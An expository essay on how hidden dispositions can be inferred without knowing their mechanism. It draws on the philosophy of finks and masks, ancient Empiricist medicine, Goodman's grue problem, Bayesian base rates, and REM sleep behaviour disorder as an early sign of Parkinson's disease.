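# Inferring hidden dispositions from early signs and behaviour without knowing the mechanism

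## What a hidden disposition is and why it is hard to observe

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when a certain condition arises. Philosophers' usual example is fragility. A wine glass that nobody has ever struck is fragile, although nothing in its history shows it. People, animals and machines have dispositions too. A patient may be liable to react badly to a drug she has never taken, and a man may be quick to anger although nobody has yet provoked him. Doctors, psychologists and engineers often need to know about such tendencies before they show, and often have to judge without knowing the mechanism that would produce them.

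A disposition's trigger, which philosophers also call a stimulus, is the condition that brings out a response, and the response is the disposition's manifestation. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives the example of a glass. Its fragility is the disposition, striking it is the trigger, and its shattering is the manifestation.

A disposition can be a capacity or a propensity. A capacity is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it has done it. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. A dog may have the capacity to bite through a leather glove, but we cannot learn from measuring its jaws whether it has a propensity to bite, bark or back away when a stranger reaches for its bowl.

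The mechanism is the set of parts and processes inside a system that produce its behaviour; in the glass, it is the microstructure through which a blow causes a crack. Behavioural evidence consists of observations of what a system does, including its history and its responses to tests, made without inspecting its inside. An early sign is an observable feature that precedes the manifestation and is statistically associated with it. Paterson (2021) mentions an athlete whose strength an observer can tell from the shape of their arms, without seeing them lift anything. Paterson also reports a view that people first learn of dispositions by witnessing their manifestations and only later recognise them by combining perception and inference. On that view, somebody had to watch strong people lift things before anyone could recognise strength from the shape of an arm.

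Philosophers who wanted all scientific language to rest on observation had difficulty with dispositions that had not yet shown themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Rudolf Carnap proposed to introduce the word "soluble" by the rule that if someone puts x into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule determines whether a lump of sugar is soluble only if the lump has been put into water. Carnap accepted this gap, but many others did not. The gap matters for prediction, because anyone who wants to predict whether a lump will dissolve needs an answer while it is still dry.

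### The conditional analysis and its failures

The natural way to cover the dry lump is to speak of what would happen. This is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed:

x is disposed to R under T if and only if x would do R if T occurred.

Here x is the thing, R the response and T the trigger. The right-hand side is a counterfactual, a statement about a situation that may never occur. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) judged this analysis false and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin. If the analysis were correct, we could in principle find out about a disposition simply by applying the trigger and watching.

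Martin's counterexample is a fink, something that adds or removes a disposition when the disposition's trigger occurs. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a machine attached to a dead wire detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live at that moment. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is then true, even though the untouched wire is dead. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the conditional is false even though the untouched wire has the disposition.

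An obvious objection is that the response should come first if the disposition takes even a moment to vanish, and that the example is too fantastic to prove much if the disposition vanishes instantly. Lewis replied that many responses take time to build up. If the response is a current that is large enough and lasts long enough to electrocute someone, the reverse-cycle machine could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

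A mask, by contrast, leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing when the trigger is present. Packing material keeps a glass from breaking when it is struck, but does not alter the glass. An antidote does the same to a poison. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, points out that masks can also be partial. Bubble wrap might lower the chance of breakage from 100% to 10%, or let the glass crack without shattering, so a masked disposition can still manifest sometimes. Turyn adds that the wrap masks the glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops it. Observing what actually happens is therefore not enough to show whether a mask is in place.

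A mimic produces the response in a thing that lacks the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. Every dish struck within his earshot ends up broken, yet most philosophers would still refuse to call the dishes fragile. Lewis was less sure. He thought the concept of fragility requires that the thing break through a certain direct and standard process, but he noted that other concepts have no such requirement. Everyone calls HIV lethal, for example, though it kills largely by disabling the body's defences against other pathogens. Whether a response counts as a manifestation or as mimicry can thus depend on the route from trigger to response, which is not always visible from outside.

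Neither a response to the trigger nor the lack of one proves whether the disposition was there. For example, touching a live wire behind a fast breaker is as harmless as touching a dead one. Chance can also prevent a response without masking the disposition, as when a fair coin, which is disposed to land heads in half its tosses, lands tails. If the trigger produces no response in one trial, the disposition may be absent, a fink may have removed it, a mask may have blocked it, or the result may be due to chance.

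Trials are still useful. Lewis granted that the conditional holds as a rough generalisation, since fragile things mostly break when struck. But a trial is less informative where interference is common, and interference may be common where the stakes are high. For example, people pack their most fragile and valuable objects with the most care.

Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis in ways that bear on what an investigator should look for. Lewis's version requires the thing to have some intrinsic property, one that belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. If the trigger occurred and the thing kept that property for long enough, the property and the trigger would together cause the response. This deals with finks, because the live wire would conduct if it kept its free electrons. Critics answer that it does not deal with masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure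 throughout and still does not break.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that x has the disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the trigger occurs, where each case specifies everything that could affect the outcome. A packed glass is still fragile on this view because it would break in enough of the possible cases in which it is struck. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure proportions over infinitely many cases, or to weight likely cases against remote ones. The proposal still implies that applying a trigger under many different conditions is more informative than repeating it under the same conditions.

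A third response is to describe the disposition more specifically. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck. Turyn objects that neither ordinary speakers nor scientists ever list every relevant condition, and that no list could guarantee the outcome if the laws of nature involve chance.

### Whether a thing can mask its own disposition

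The packing and the styrofoam-hater are separate from the things they interfere with. Philosophers disagree about whether a fink or a mask can be part of the thing itself. Whether a system that always suppresses a disposition still has it depends on the answer.

Choi denies that a disposition's finks and masks can be intrinsic to the thing that has it. Handfield and Bird agree. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, they argue that a person cannot have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule that her own contrary dispositions mask, since some of those contrary dispositions are lasting and intrinsic to her. By contrast, Ashwell (2010) argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* that anyone who accepts finks and masks, and who takes standard dispositions to be intrinsic, should accept intrinsic finks and masks too. Randolph Clarke describes a strong man who acquires an internal condition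 that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Until he touches one, he has as much muscle as before, so Clarke concludes that he is still strong.

Choi replies, as Kittle (2015) explains in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, that by this reasoning things would have dispositions they actually lack. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but a dense layer of oxide forms on its first contact with oxygen and protects it. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but stays up because it can fly. Choi argues that if inner masks exist, then aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall from the sky.

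Kittle thinks the absurdity comes from leaving the circumstances unstated. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. Ascribing opposite dispositions to a thing is a problem only if both are strong and the circumstances are the same. Two weak ones are compatible. For example, a young footballer who carries the ball all the way in 30% of his runs and drops it in 20% might count as having both dispositions.

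*On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (Tugby, 2016) describes a system that restrains itself, an imaginary robot called Batfink. Batfink carries enough charge to kill any living being that touches it, but a built-in modulator disconnects its battery at the moment of contact. If Batfink has no disposition to electrocute, then removing the modulator must give it one. But the only change to the robot would be the modulator's absence, and Tugby holds that an absence cannot give a thing a new disposition. He concludes that Batfink had the disposition all along.

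From this he draws a test with two conditions. The object must have a part that people would ordinarily say gives it the disposition, and it must be possible to remove the restraint physically without making any other positive change. Batfink passes, but aluminium fails because the only way to stop it from forming the oxide skin is to turn it into another material. The bird also passes, which Tugby accepts because a bird has to work constantly to stay in the air.

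The weak point is Tugby's premise about absences. Lewis, for example, did not want to exclude negative properties from the causes of a disposition. But his analysis gives the same result for Batfink in a different way, because if the battery stayed connected while someone touched the robot, that person would die. He also accepted that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, provided one of them is finkish. The case for inner restraints therefore does not depend only on Tugby's premise.

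Both sides expect the next touch to be harmless, but they disagree about what a thousand harmless touches show. Choi takes them as what one would expect from a robot without the disposition, while Tugby takes them as showing that the modulator has worked a thousand times and the charge remains. The difference matters in practice once the modulator can wear out or someone can remove it, so it is more useful to count an inner restraint as a mask or a fink than to declare the disposition absent. But Tugby's test requires knowledge of the robot's parts, so an observer who could only touch Batfink could not apply it.

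### Three questions and the evidence for them

People often run together whether a disposition is present, how strong it is, and what produces it.

Whether an object has a disposition has no definite answer until someone specifies the trigger and the circumstances. Kittle imagines a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they break when she drops them at temperatures of 10 to 20 kelvin. In her kitchen, where it is much warmer, she would class a rod from the breakable pile as unbreakable. The rod has the same properties in both places, but she is asking about a different disposition in each.

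Dispositions vary in strength, both in how often they produce a response and in how severe the response is. An irascible man may lose his temper at only half of the provocations he meets, whereas people expect a soluble substance to dissolve nearly every time. The same blow may crack one glass and shatter another. A single trial with a yes-or-no result measures neither frequency nor severity.

The same outward tendency can have different causes. Lewis noted that different fragile things may owe their fragility to different properties, and he imagined a glass that, when struck, would swap one such property for another and still break, so that an observer would not notice the change. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is identical with the property that underlies it or is the further property of having some such underlying property. On either view, one can know that a glass has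 a property that would make it break without knowing which property it is. In that sense, one can investigate whether a disposition is present and how strong it is without knowing the mechanism.

Five kinds of evidence can bear on hidden dispositions. The simplest is the behaviour of similar cases. If other glasses from the same production line broke, this one probably would too, provided they are alike in ways that justify the prediction. Early signs are features an observer can already see that are linked to a later manifestation. When a disposition runs in families, relatives' histories can raise or lower the estimated probability that a member has it, even if that member has shown nothing so far. A challenge test applies the trigger or a safe substitute for it, and finks and masks threaten this kind of evidence most directly. Elicited performance is what a person or an animal does when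 an investigator arranges conditions to bring out a capacity. Success is strong evidence of the capacity unless something else could have produced the same result, such as an unnoticed cue from the experimenter. Failure is weaker evidence that the capacity is absent, because fatigue, fright or a misunderstood task can mask it.

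## Reasoning from similar cases without hidden causes

Someone who expects a wine glass to break because others from the same production line broke is reasoning from similar cases. The Empiricists, a school of ancient Greek doctors who named themselves after the Greek word for experience, held that medicine needed only this kind of reasoning. They thought a doctor could learn what helps the sick by observing and remembering, without a theory of the body's hidden workings. The Rationalists, whom some writers call Dogmatists, replied that nobody can treat a disease properly without knowing its hidden cause. *Hellenistic medical epistemology* (Hankinson, 1998) dates the debate to the Hellenistic period, from 323 to 31 BC, and places it largely in Alexandria.

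We know the Empiricists' views mainly from their critics' reports. The main source is Galen of Pergamon, a second-century AD doctor who thought that medicine needed both reason and experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient and Medieval Empiricism* (2017). Galen was nineteen at most when he wrote *On Medical Experience*, as Kupreeva explains in *Galen's Empiricist Background*. He based it on a two-day debate between his teacher Pelops, a Rationalist, and an Empiricist called Philip. The full text exists only in an Arabic translation. The Empiricist's speech fills seventy-seven manuscript pages and the Rationalist's thirteen, so Galen gave ample space to a view he did not share. The Roman encyclopaedist Celsus also describes both schools in *De Medicina* (translated 1935). Because we depend on such reports, an Empiricist argument that looks weak may have been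 reported badly.

### Observation, records and the transition to the similar

The Empiricist method starts with what a doctor sees for himself. He may notice by chance that patients improve after eating less, try a remedy on purpose, or repeat something that worked before. A single success does not count as medical knowledge. He has to see enough cases to know whether the result follows always, usually, about half the time or rarely, so he must remember the failures too. Empiricists called this kind of knowledge a theorem.

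Galen's Empiricist explains why a few cases are not enough. Suppose a remedy helps 200 people and has the opposite effect on 20. A doctor's first six patients might include three of each, and he could not know how unusual his sample was. If the 220 patients came in random order, only about one doctor in a hundred would see that even split. But about 56% would see six successes in a row, and might wrongly conclude that the remedy always works.

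The Rationalist in the debate objected that no number of observations could ever be enough for expert knowledge. One is not enough, and adding one more to an insufficient collection never seems to make the difference. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. Kupreeva argues that the puzzle does not apply to the Empiricist, because he estimates a proportion from mixed observations rather than accumulating identical ones. This is a good reply, but it does not settle when the doctor can stop observing, because the estimate becomes more reliable gradually and no particular patient makes it reliable.

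Since no doctor sees enough patients in one lifetime, the Empiricists also relied on observations recorded by others. Galen's Empiricist cites Hippocrates' *Epidemics*, a collection of case notes, as a record of what its author had observed. The Rationalist asks how a doctor could tell that his patient had the disease another doctor had described, unless he had seen both cases. Symptoms vary widely between patients, and one observer may miss what another notices.

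The Empiricists defined a disease as a group of symptoms that appear, grow and decline together. Phrenitis, a feverish delirium, is still phrenitis whatever the season and whether or not the patient has eaten, just as Socrates is still Socrates after a bath. Experience shows which features stay together and which come and go, which lets doctors match a new patient with an old record. But Kupreeva points out that the Empiricists never explain what makes phrenitis one disease, except to say that experience can establish that it is.

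When the records did not cover a disease or remedy, Empiricist doctors used what they called the transition to the similar. In the examples in Galen's *On the Sects for Beginners*, a doctor may try a remedy for one skin inflammation on a similar one, carry a treatment over from the arm to the leg, or give medlars for diarrhoea when he cannot get quinces. Theodas, an Empiricist, called this step "reasonable experience". Others called the resulting knowledge "practised", because only someone with long practice in medicine could find things out this way.

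In the transition to the similar, a doctor supposes that an untested case has the same disposition as similar cases he has tested. If patients with one inflammation tended to recover when given a remedy, he supposes that patients with a similar inflammation have the same tendency, and he tests this by trying the remedy on them. Kupreeva calls the transition the most controversial part of the method. The difficulty is that any two diseases are alike in some ways and different in others, and the Empiricist has only an experienced doctor's judgement to decide which resemblances matter. He relies on the same judgement to decide whether two patients have the same disease, so the difficulty also affects how he counts his own cases.

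### Things hidden for now and things hidden for good

The Empiricists accepted epilogism, which is inference to something hidden now but observable at other times. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a bladder abscess, one of them can cut with a lancet and look. A doctor may likewise infer a bladder stone, because doctors have found stones in other patients and can check for one in this patient.

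The ancient Empiricist doctors rejected analogism, which is inference from what people can observe to something nobody can ever observe. Their example was the cause of inflammation. Some Rationalists thought a hot substance flowed into the organ, others that blood entered it from the arteries and veins, and others that atoms blocked its invisible pores. Cutting into the organ with a lancet would not show which of them was right.

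The two kinds of inference could lead to different treatments. Galen's Empiricist describes a doctor who forbids anyone to speak to patients with an illness known as loss of memory, because he believes that a membrane around the brain is inflamed and that movement is bad for any inflamed organ. Another doctor advises rousing these patients and keeping them awake, because he has often sat with them and, unlike the first doctor, has seen them get worse otherwise.

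Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century AD (*Sextus Empiricus*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014), drew a closely related distinction between two kinds of sign. A commemorative sign reminds the observer of something he has seen together with it before, as smoke reminds him of fire and a scar reminds him of a wound. An indicative sign is supposed to reveal, by its own nature, something nobody has ever observed. Some philosophers, for example, took the body's movements to be an indicative sign of a soul.

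Sextus accepted commemorative signs and rejected indicative ones. He pointed out that illiterate helmsmen can forecast storms, and that a dog can follow an animal's footprints without forming any judgement about what a footprint implies. *Skeptic Semiotics* (1983) also concludes that commemorative signs would let a doctor treat symptoms without any theory. Celsus offers some support for this, reporting that the doctors of his day had changed some of Hippocrates' treatments but still admitted that the ancients were the best at predicting the course of an illness.

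Sextus describes some things as hidden only for the moment, such as the city of Athens for someone who is elsewhere and could travel there. A patient's tendency to react badly to a drug is hidden in much the same way. Doctors have seen the reaction in other patients, and giving this patient the drug would usually bring it out if she has the tendency. An Empiricist could therefore accept the claim that she would react badly, even though nobody has observed the tendency in her, while refusing to speculate about what inside her would cause the reaction. If the reaction is dangerous, however, nobody should give her the drug to find out, and all the evidence has to come from other people.

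The line between the two kinds of inference also moves as hidden causes become observable. A common ancient example of an indicative sign was sweat, from which the Stoics are supposed to have inferred that the skin has invisible pores. Anyone with a good magnifying glass can now see the pores. The Empiricists were right that nobody could check such claims at the time, but they could not know which hidden causes people would later be able to observe.

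### The dispute about unfamiliar cases

The Rationalists' best argument was that new kinds of disease sometimes appear, and practice has taught doctors nothing about them. Jeremy Howick's essay for the James Lind Library (2016) reprints the passages in which Celsus sets out their case. They said that a doctor who does not ask how such a disease began has no reason to choose one remedy over another. They accepted that experience was necessary, but said that earlier doctors had first worked out what might suit a patient and then tested the idea.

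They also doubted that an Empiricist could learn the right lesson from the cases he did see. A patient who recovers has usually slept, eaten, changed his habits and taken several remedies. Someone who refuses to think about causes can memorise all of these but cannot tell which helped. A doctor who recorded only which symptoms occurred would also miss that their order can matter. According to Galen's Rationalist, convulsions after lethargy are not a sign of death, but lethargy after convulsions is a bad sign.

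Galen later made the argument about new diseases more general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Empiricists have no systematic way to choose a treatment for cases unlike those they have already met. The transition to the similar only partly answers this objection. Suppose a new fever has the rash of one known disease and the daily rise and fall of another, and each disease's remedy makes the other disease worse. An Empiricist can try one remedy and see what happens, but his method does not tell him which to try first, and the patient may not survive a wrong choice.

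Galen also pressed the Empiricists on what makes two cases similar. He imagined two of them, Menodotus and Serapion, both suffering from phrenitis. Since they are different men, their cases can be "the same" only in being the same kind of illness. Galen concluded that anyone who talks about phrenitis has already accepted that diseases come in kinds. He thought this admission would force the Empiricists to give up on medicine from experience alone. But an Empiricist could accept that there are kinds and still say that doctors find them by observing which symptoms occur together, though he would still have to explain which shared symptoms make cases the same kind of illness.

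The Empiricists replied that theories of hidden causes could not fill the gap, because nobody could settle the disagreements between the theorists. Galen's Empiricist lists six Rationalist views about digestion: that it is like cooking, that it is like decay, that food dissolves into juice, that the body grinds food up, that a kind of breath called pneuma digests it, and that digestion does not happen at all. Yet all these doctors agreed about which foods are easy to digest. The Empiricist concluded that their agreement must come from experience, since their theories could not have produced it.

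He added that Rationalists often explained facts they had not properly established. One argued that digestion is a kind of cooking because rockfish both cooks and digests faster than beef. But some people digest beef more easily than rockfish, and a doctor who met one of these people first might invent a theory to explain why beef is more digestible.

The Empiricists in Celsus make similar points. They ask why anyone should believe Hippocrates rather than Herophilus, when both argue plausibly and both have cured people. They also note that knowing the cause is not always enough to find the treatment. Everyone can see what caused a wound, for example, but still not know how to heal it. If evident causes help so little, they argue, doubtful ones must help even less.

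These arguments show that doctors had no good reason to trust the Rationalists' theories, but not that every theory of hidden causes must be untrustworthy. The digestion example is strong evidence that the theories added nothing to advice about familiar foods, but doctors already had plenty of experience with those. The Rationalists claimed to be most useful where doctors had no experience to rely on, and there the Empiricists' only argument was the lack of agreement. Celsus, who took a position in between, wanted doctors to base their practice on evident causes and keep obscure causes for study. Howick considers him closer to the Empiricists and places modern evidence-based medicine in the same tradition.

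### Carnap's rule and the search for kinds

The choice between similarities returned in the twentieth century, when philosophers tried to define words such as "soluble" in terms of what people can observe. Write W(x) for "someone puts x in water", D(x) for "x dissolves" and S(x) for "x is soluble". The obvious definition is:

S(x) if and only if (if W(x), then D(x)).

In the logic that Carnap was using, however, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A stone that nobody ever puts in water would therefore be soluble. Carnap's rule for "soluble" is a reduction sentence, which avoids this result by putting the test first:

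If W(x), then (S(x) if and only if D(x)).

The rule leaves the dry stone undecided, just as it did the dry lump of sugar. Similarly, an Empiricist doctor who refused to make the transition to the similar could describe the patients he had treated but could not say anything about the next one.

The natural remedy is to judge untested things by tested things of the same kind. On this proposal, x is soluble if and only if it belongs to some kind K such that someone has tested at least one member of K by putting it in water, and every member tested this way has dissolved. An untested lump of sugar then counts as soluble because the tested lumps dissolved.

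The definition works only if something limits what can count as a kind. Let K consist of one lump of sugar that dissolved yesterday and one stone that will never be put in water. Every member of K that has been put in water has dissolved, so the definition makes the stone soluble. If we instead pair the stone with a pebble from a river bed, which has been in water without dissolving, the definition makes the stone insoluble. Nobody would accept "this lump or that stone" as a genuine kind, but the definition does not rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers such as Kaila and Storer kept looking for a definition in this sort of logic, before most of their colleagues gave up and turned to statements about what would happen.

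### Goodman's argument and "grue"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought dispositions were less mysterious than they seemed, though he admitted that they can look "ethereal" beside properties such as size and shape. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), he argued that calling an untested thing soluble means extending a description to it from things that dissolved when tested, which requires no insight into a hidden power. Goodman called this projection. The problem of hidden dispositions is then a case of the general problem of induction, which is how to get from examined cases to unexamined ones.

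Goodman then showed that this general problem is harder than it looks. If people have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, it seems reasonable to expect the next one to be green too. We can then define a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

Each of the thousand emeralds is green, and someone examined it before 2030, so each is also grue. The evidence therefore fits two generalisations equally well:

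- All emeralds are green.
- All emeralds are grue.

If all emeralds are green, an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031 will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because nobody will have examined it before 2030. Examining more emeralds before 2030 will not help decide between the two generalisations, because every green one will fit both. The second generalisation could be true without any emerald changing colour, as long as the ones nobody had examined before 2030 were blue all along.

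Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. This was his answer to the common objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Suppose a thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define a "green" thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise. For that speaker, the definition of "green" would mention a date. The logic of the definitions alone does not favour either vocabulary.

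The same trick works for dispositions. Call a lump "soluble-for-now" if someone puts it in water before 2030 and it dissolves, or if nobody puts it in water before then and it would stay solid in water. Every lump of sugar that has dissolved in tea is both soluble and soluble-for-now. But a lump that stays dry until 2030 would dissolve in water if it is soluble, and would stay solid if it is soluble-for-now. The tests done so far fit both descriptions, so they can't show which one is true of an untested lump.

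The problem commonly takes more realistic forms than sugar that stops dissolving in 2030. The Empiricists in Celsus believed that patients in Rome, Egypt and Gaul needed different treatment. If a doctor has tested a remedy only in Rome, his results fit the claim that it helps everyone as well as they fit the claim that it helps people in Rome and harms people in Egypt. He can settle this question by testing the remedy in Egypt. But a new patient will still differ from the earlier ones in age, diet or the time of year they are treated, and for every such difference there is a generalisation that fits all the old cases but implies that the remedy will fail for the new patient. The doctor cannot test all these generalisations before he treats anyone.

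Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used words in the past. They have made many successful predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better "entrenched", and we should use it to predict when the two conflict. An experienced Empiricist would have said something similar, since he trusted the similarities that had served doctors well before. Goodman's solution describes good practice fairly accurately, but a critic can reply that past success with a word is itself a fact about examined cases, so relying on it assumes that successful words will go on succeeding. Entrenchment also helps least with a new disease or a new kind of machine, where nobody yet has a settled vocabulary.

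### Quine on dispositions as place-holders

W. V. Quine accepted Goodman's point that everything depends on which similarities count, but thought science could do better than habit. In *Natural Kinds* (1969) he proposed that a soluble thing is one similar, in some relevant way, to the things that dissolve. Before chemists understood dissolving, nobody could say what that similarity was, and the word "soluble" was a placeholder for a mechanism not yet found. Once chemists had described the structure that lets water pull a solid apart, they could say that a lump had that structure, without mentioning similarity.

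Quine also argued that people prefer "green" to "grue" because green things strike them as more alike than grue things do. He thought people are born with this sense of likeness, and that natural selection favoured ancestors in whom it led to true expectations about food and danger. This gives us less reason to trust the sense in medicine, since being able to guess which patients would react badly to an anaesthetic would hardly have helped our ancestors survive. Quine stressed that science often overrules the inborn sense. A marsupial mouse looks much more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because of its ancestry.

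Quine disagrees with the Empiricists here. They would have let a doctor use the word "soluble", or "liable to phrenitis", indefinitely without asking about the mechanism. Quine thinks that using such a word commits the speaker to there being a mechanism to find. Finding it can be hard, because one disposition word may cover several mechanisms, as Lewis's point about fragile things implies. Similarity to tested cases would then be a poor guide if the tested cases had one mechanism and the new case had another. Still, doctors and chemists used such words successfully for centuries before they knew any of the mechanisms, so a disposition can be ascribed before its mechanism is found.

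### Whether an appeal to mechanisms avoids the problem

If "grue" is a problem for the Empiricist's generalisation about lumps, it is also a problem for the Rationalist's generalisation about molecules. A modern Rationalist might say that he expects the dry lump to dissolve because he knows how water acts on sugar molecules, not because of what other lumps have done. But he knows this from experiments on samples that chemists have already examined. Those experiments fit the law that water always separates sugar molecules, and they fit equally well a law that it does so only in samples tested before 2030.

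Someone who reasons from a mechanism also has to decide that the new case has the same mechanism as the old ones. Sometimes he can inspect it, but often he infers its structure from its resemblance to things that others have taken apart. The Empiricists raised this problem about anatomy in a passage of Celsus that Kupreeva quotes. They argue that fear, pain, hunger and tiredness alter even an uninjured body, and that cutting the body open must change the organs far more, so what an anatomist sees in a corpse may not hold for a living patient. The Rationalist who compared digestion to cooking thought he was reasoning about causes, but he was also judging similarity, and he judged it wrongly.

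Knowing the mechanism can still narrow down which ordinary similarities to rely on. A chemist who knows how sugar dissolves has good reason to ignore the lump's shape and where it was bought, and to pay attention to the water's temperature. Her reason is stronger than records of sugar lumps alone could make it, because the same molecular account has also worked for thousands of other substances. Goodman allowed for this kind of support. If each bag opened so far from a stack has held marbles of a single colour, then one red marble from a new bag is good evidence that the rest of that bag is red, because experience with the other bags justifies relying on such a small sample.

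An Empiricist can use the same kind of support without appealing to hidden causes. Suppose his records showed that remedies that worked on the arm also worked on the leg nine times out of ten, but that remedies for one fever worked on another only three times out of ten. He would know which resemblances to trust, and roughly how much, without knowing why. The ancient Empiricists already sorted their results by frequency, so they could have sorted their transitions in the same way.

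Such records do not help with a disease unlike anything in them. A doctor with a well-tested account of the body's parts may still be able to work out what has gone wrong, because the parts are familiar even when the disease is new. Goodman's argument therefore does not answer Galen's objection. But the objection favours only a Rationalist who has such an account, and the doctors who could not agree about digestion did not have one.

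## From an early sign to a probability

The ancient Empiricists sorted their observations by how often a result followed. To judge an early sign, a doctor needs to know how often the sign appears in people who have the disposition, how often it appears in people who don't, and how common the disposition is. From these three numbers she can calculate the probability that a patient with the sign has the disposition, even if she knows nothing about the mechanism that connects them.

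### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A sign's sensitivity is the share of people with the disposition who show the sign. Its specificity is the share of people without the disposition who do not show the sign. The base rate is how common the disposition is in the person's group.

Suppose that 1% of people have some condition, and that a sign of it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Someone with the sign still probably doesn't have the condition. In a group of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 90 of them show the sign. Of the other 9,900 people, 10% show it too, which makes 990. So of the 1,080 people who show the sign, only 90, or about 8%, have the condition.

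Bayes' rule gives the answer for any such numbers. Write D for the disposition, S for the sign, and P(D | S) for the probability of D in someone who shows S:

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is:

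odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected people who show the sign. In the example, it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is again a probability of about 8%.

The odds form separates the sign's contribution from the probability the doctor should have assigned without it. If the same sign appears in a patient at a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, it multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 9, giving 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. The absence of a sign is also evidence, and in the original example someone without the sign has only about a 0.1% chance of having the condition. Exposure to a trigger without a reaction can also lower the odds, and a relative's illness can raise them.

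A doctor can multiply the odds again for a second sign if it is independent of the first. Two independent signs like the one in the example would raise the probability from 1% to 45%. But trembling hands and untidy handwriting may come from the same fault, in which case multiplying the odds for both would count that fault twice.

In 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen complained in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* that their colleagues ignored base rates. They showed that relying on a sign can cause more mistakes than ignoring it. In the example, a doctor who diagnosed everyone who had the sign and nobody else would be wrong about 1,000 people, while one who declared everybody healthy would be wrong about only 100. The sign could still be useful because it picks out a group with eight times the average risk, for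 whom a more expensive test might be worthwhile.

Bayes' rule does not determine which group the base rate should come from. A 70-year-old man at a sleep clinic belongs to both the world's 70-year-old men and the clinic's patients, and the condition may be far more common among the clinic's patients. The doctor has to decide which of the man's features matter, so the Empiricists' difficulty about similarity remains.

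### Acting out dreams as a sign of Parkinson's disease

During REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly, a healthy sleeper's muscles go limp. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder keep their muscle tone and act out their dreams, sometimes violently. Doctors call the disorder isolated (idiopathic in older papers) when no known neurological disease or other cause explains it. About 1% of people over 60 have it, according to *REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder in Multiple System Atrophy* (Giannini, Provini and colleagues, 2021).

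Many of these patients later develop Parkinson's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies or, less often, multiple system atrophy. In all three diseases the protein alpha-synuclein builds up abnormally in the nervous system. The sleep disorder probably appears first because the damage reaches the parts of the brainstem that relax the muscles during dreams. Neurologists could measure how well the sleep disorder predicts these diseases without this explanation, by following patients and counting how many developed one.

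In *Neurodegenerative Disorder Risk in Idiopathic REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* (2014), Iranzo, Fernández-Arcos and colleagues followed 174 patients diagnosed with the sleep disorder at a Barcelona sleep centre since 1991. They estimated that 33.1% would have a neurodegenerative disease within five years of the sleep diagnosis, 75.7% within ten years and 90.9% within 14. But only 65 of the 174 (37%) had been diagnosed with one by the end of the study.

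The gap arises because half the patients had been in the study for four years or less. Iranzo and colleagues allowed for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which divides the follow-up into short periods. For each period, investigators calculate what share of the people still under observation and free of disease remain free of it. They multiply these shares together. Suppose 100 patients join a study, 10 fall ill in the first year, and 60 of the others joined too recently to have had a second year. If 6 of the remaining 30 fall ill in the second year, the estimated chance of staying well for two years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The estimated risk is therefore 28%, although only 16 of the 100 have fallen ill.

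A larger study by Postuma, Iranzo and colleagues (2019), *Risk and predictors of dementia and parkinsonism in idiopathic REM sleep behaviour disorder*, followed 1,280 patients from 24 centres, of whom 352 developed dementia or parkinsonism (slow movement together with stiffness or a tremor). Postuma and colleagues put the rate at 6.3% a year, with 73.5% affected after 12 years. The yearly figure is a share of the original group, since half the patients had fallen ill after eight years and 50% divided by eight is about 6.3%. If 6.3% of those still healthy fell ill each year, only 54% would be affected after 12 years.

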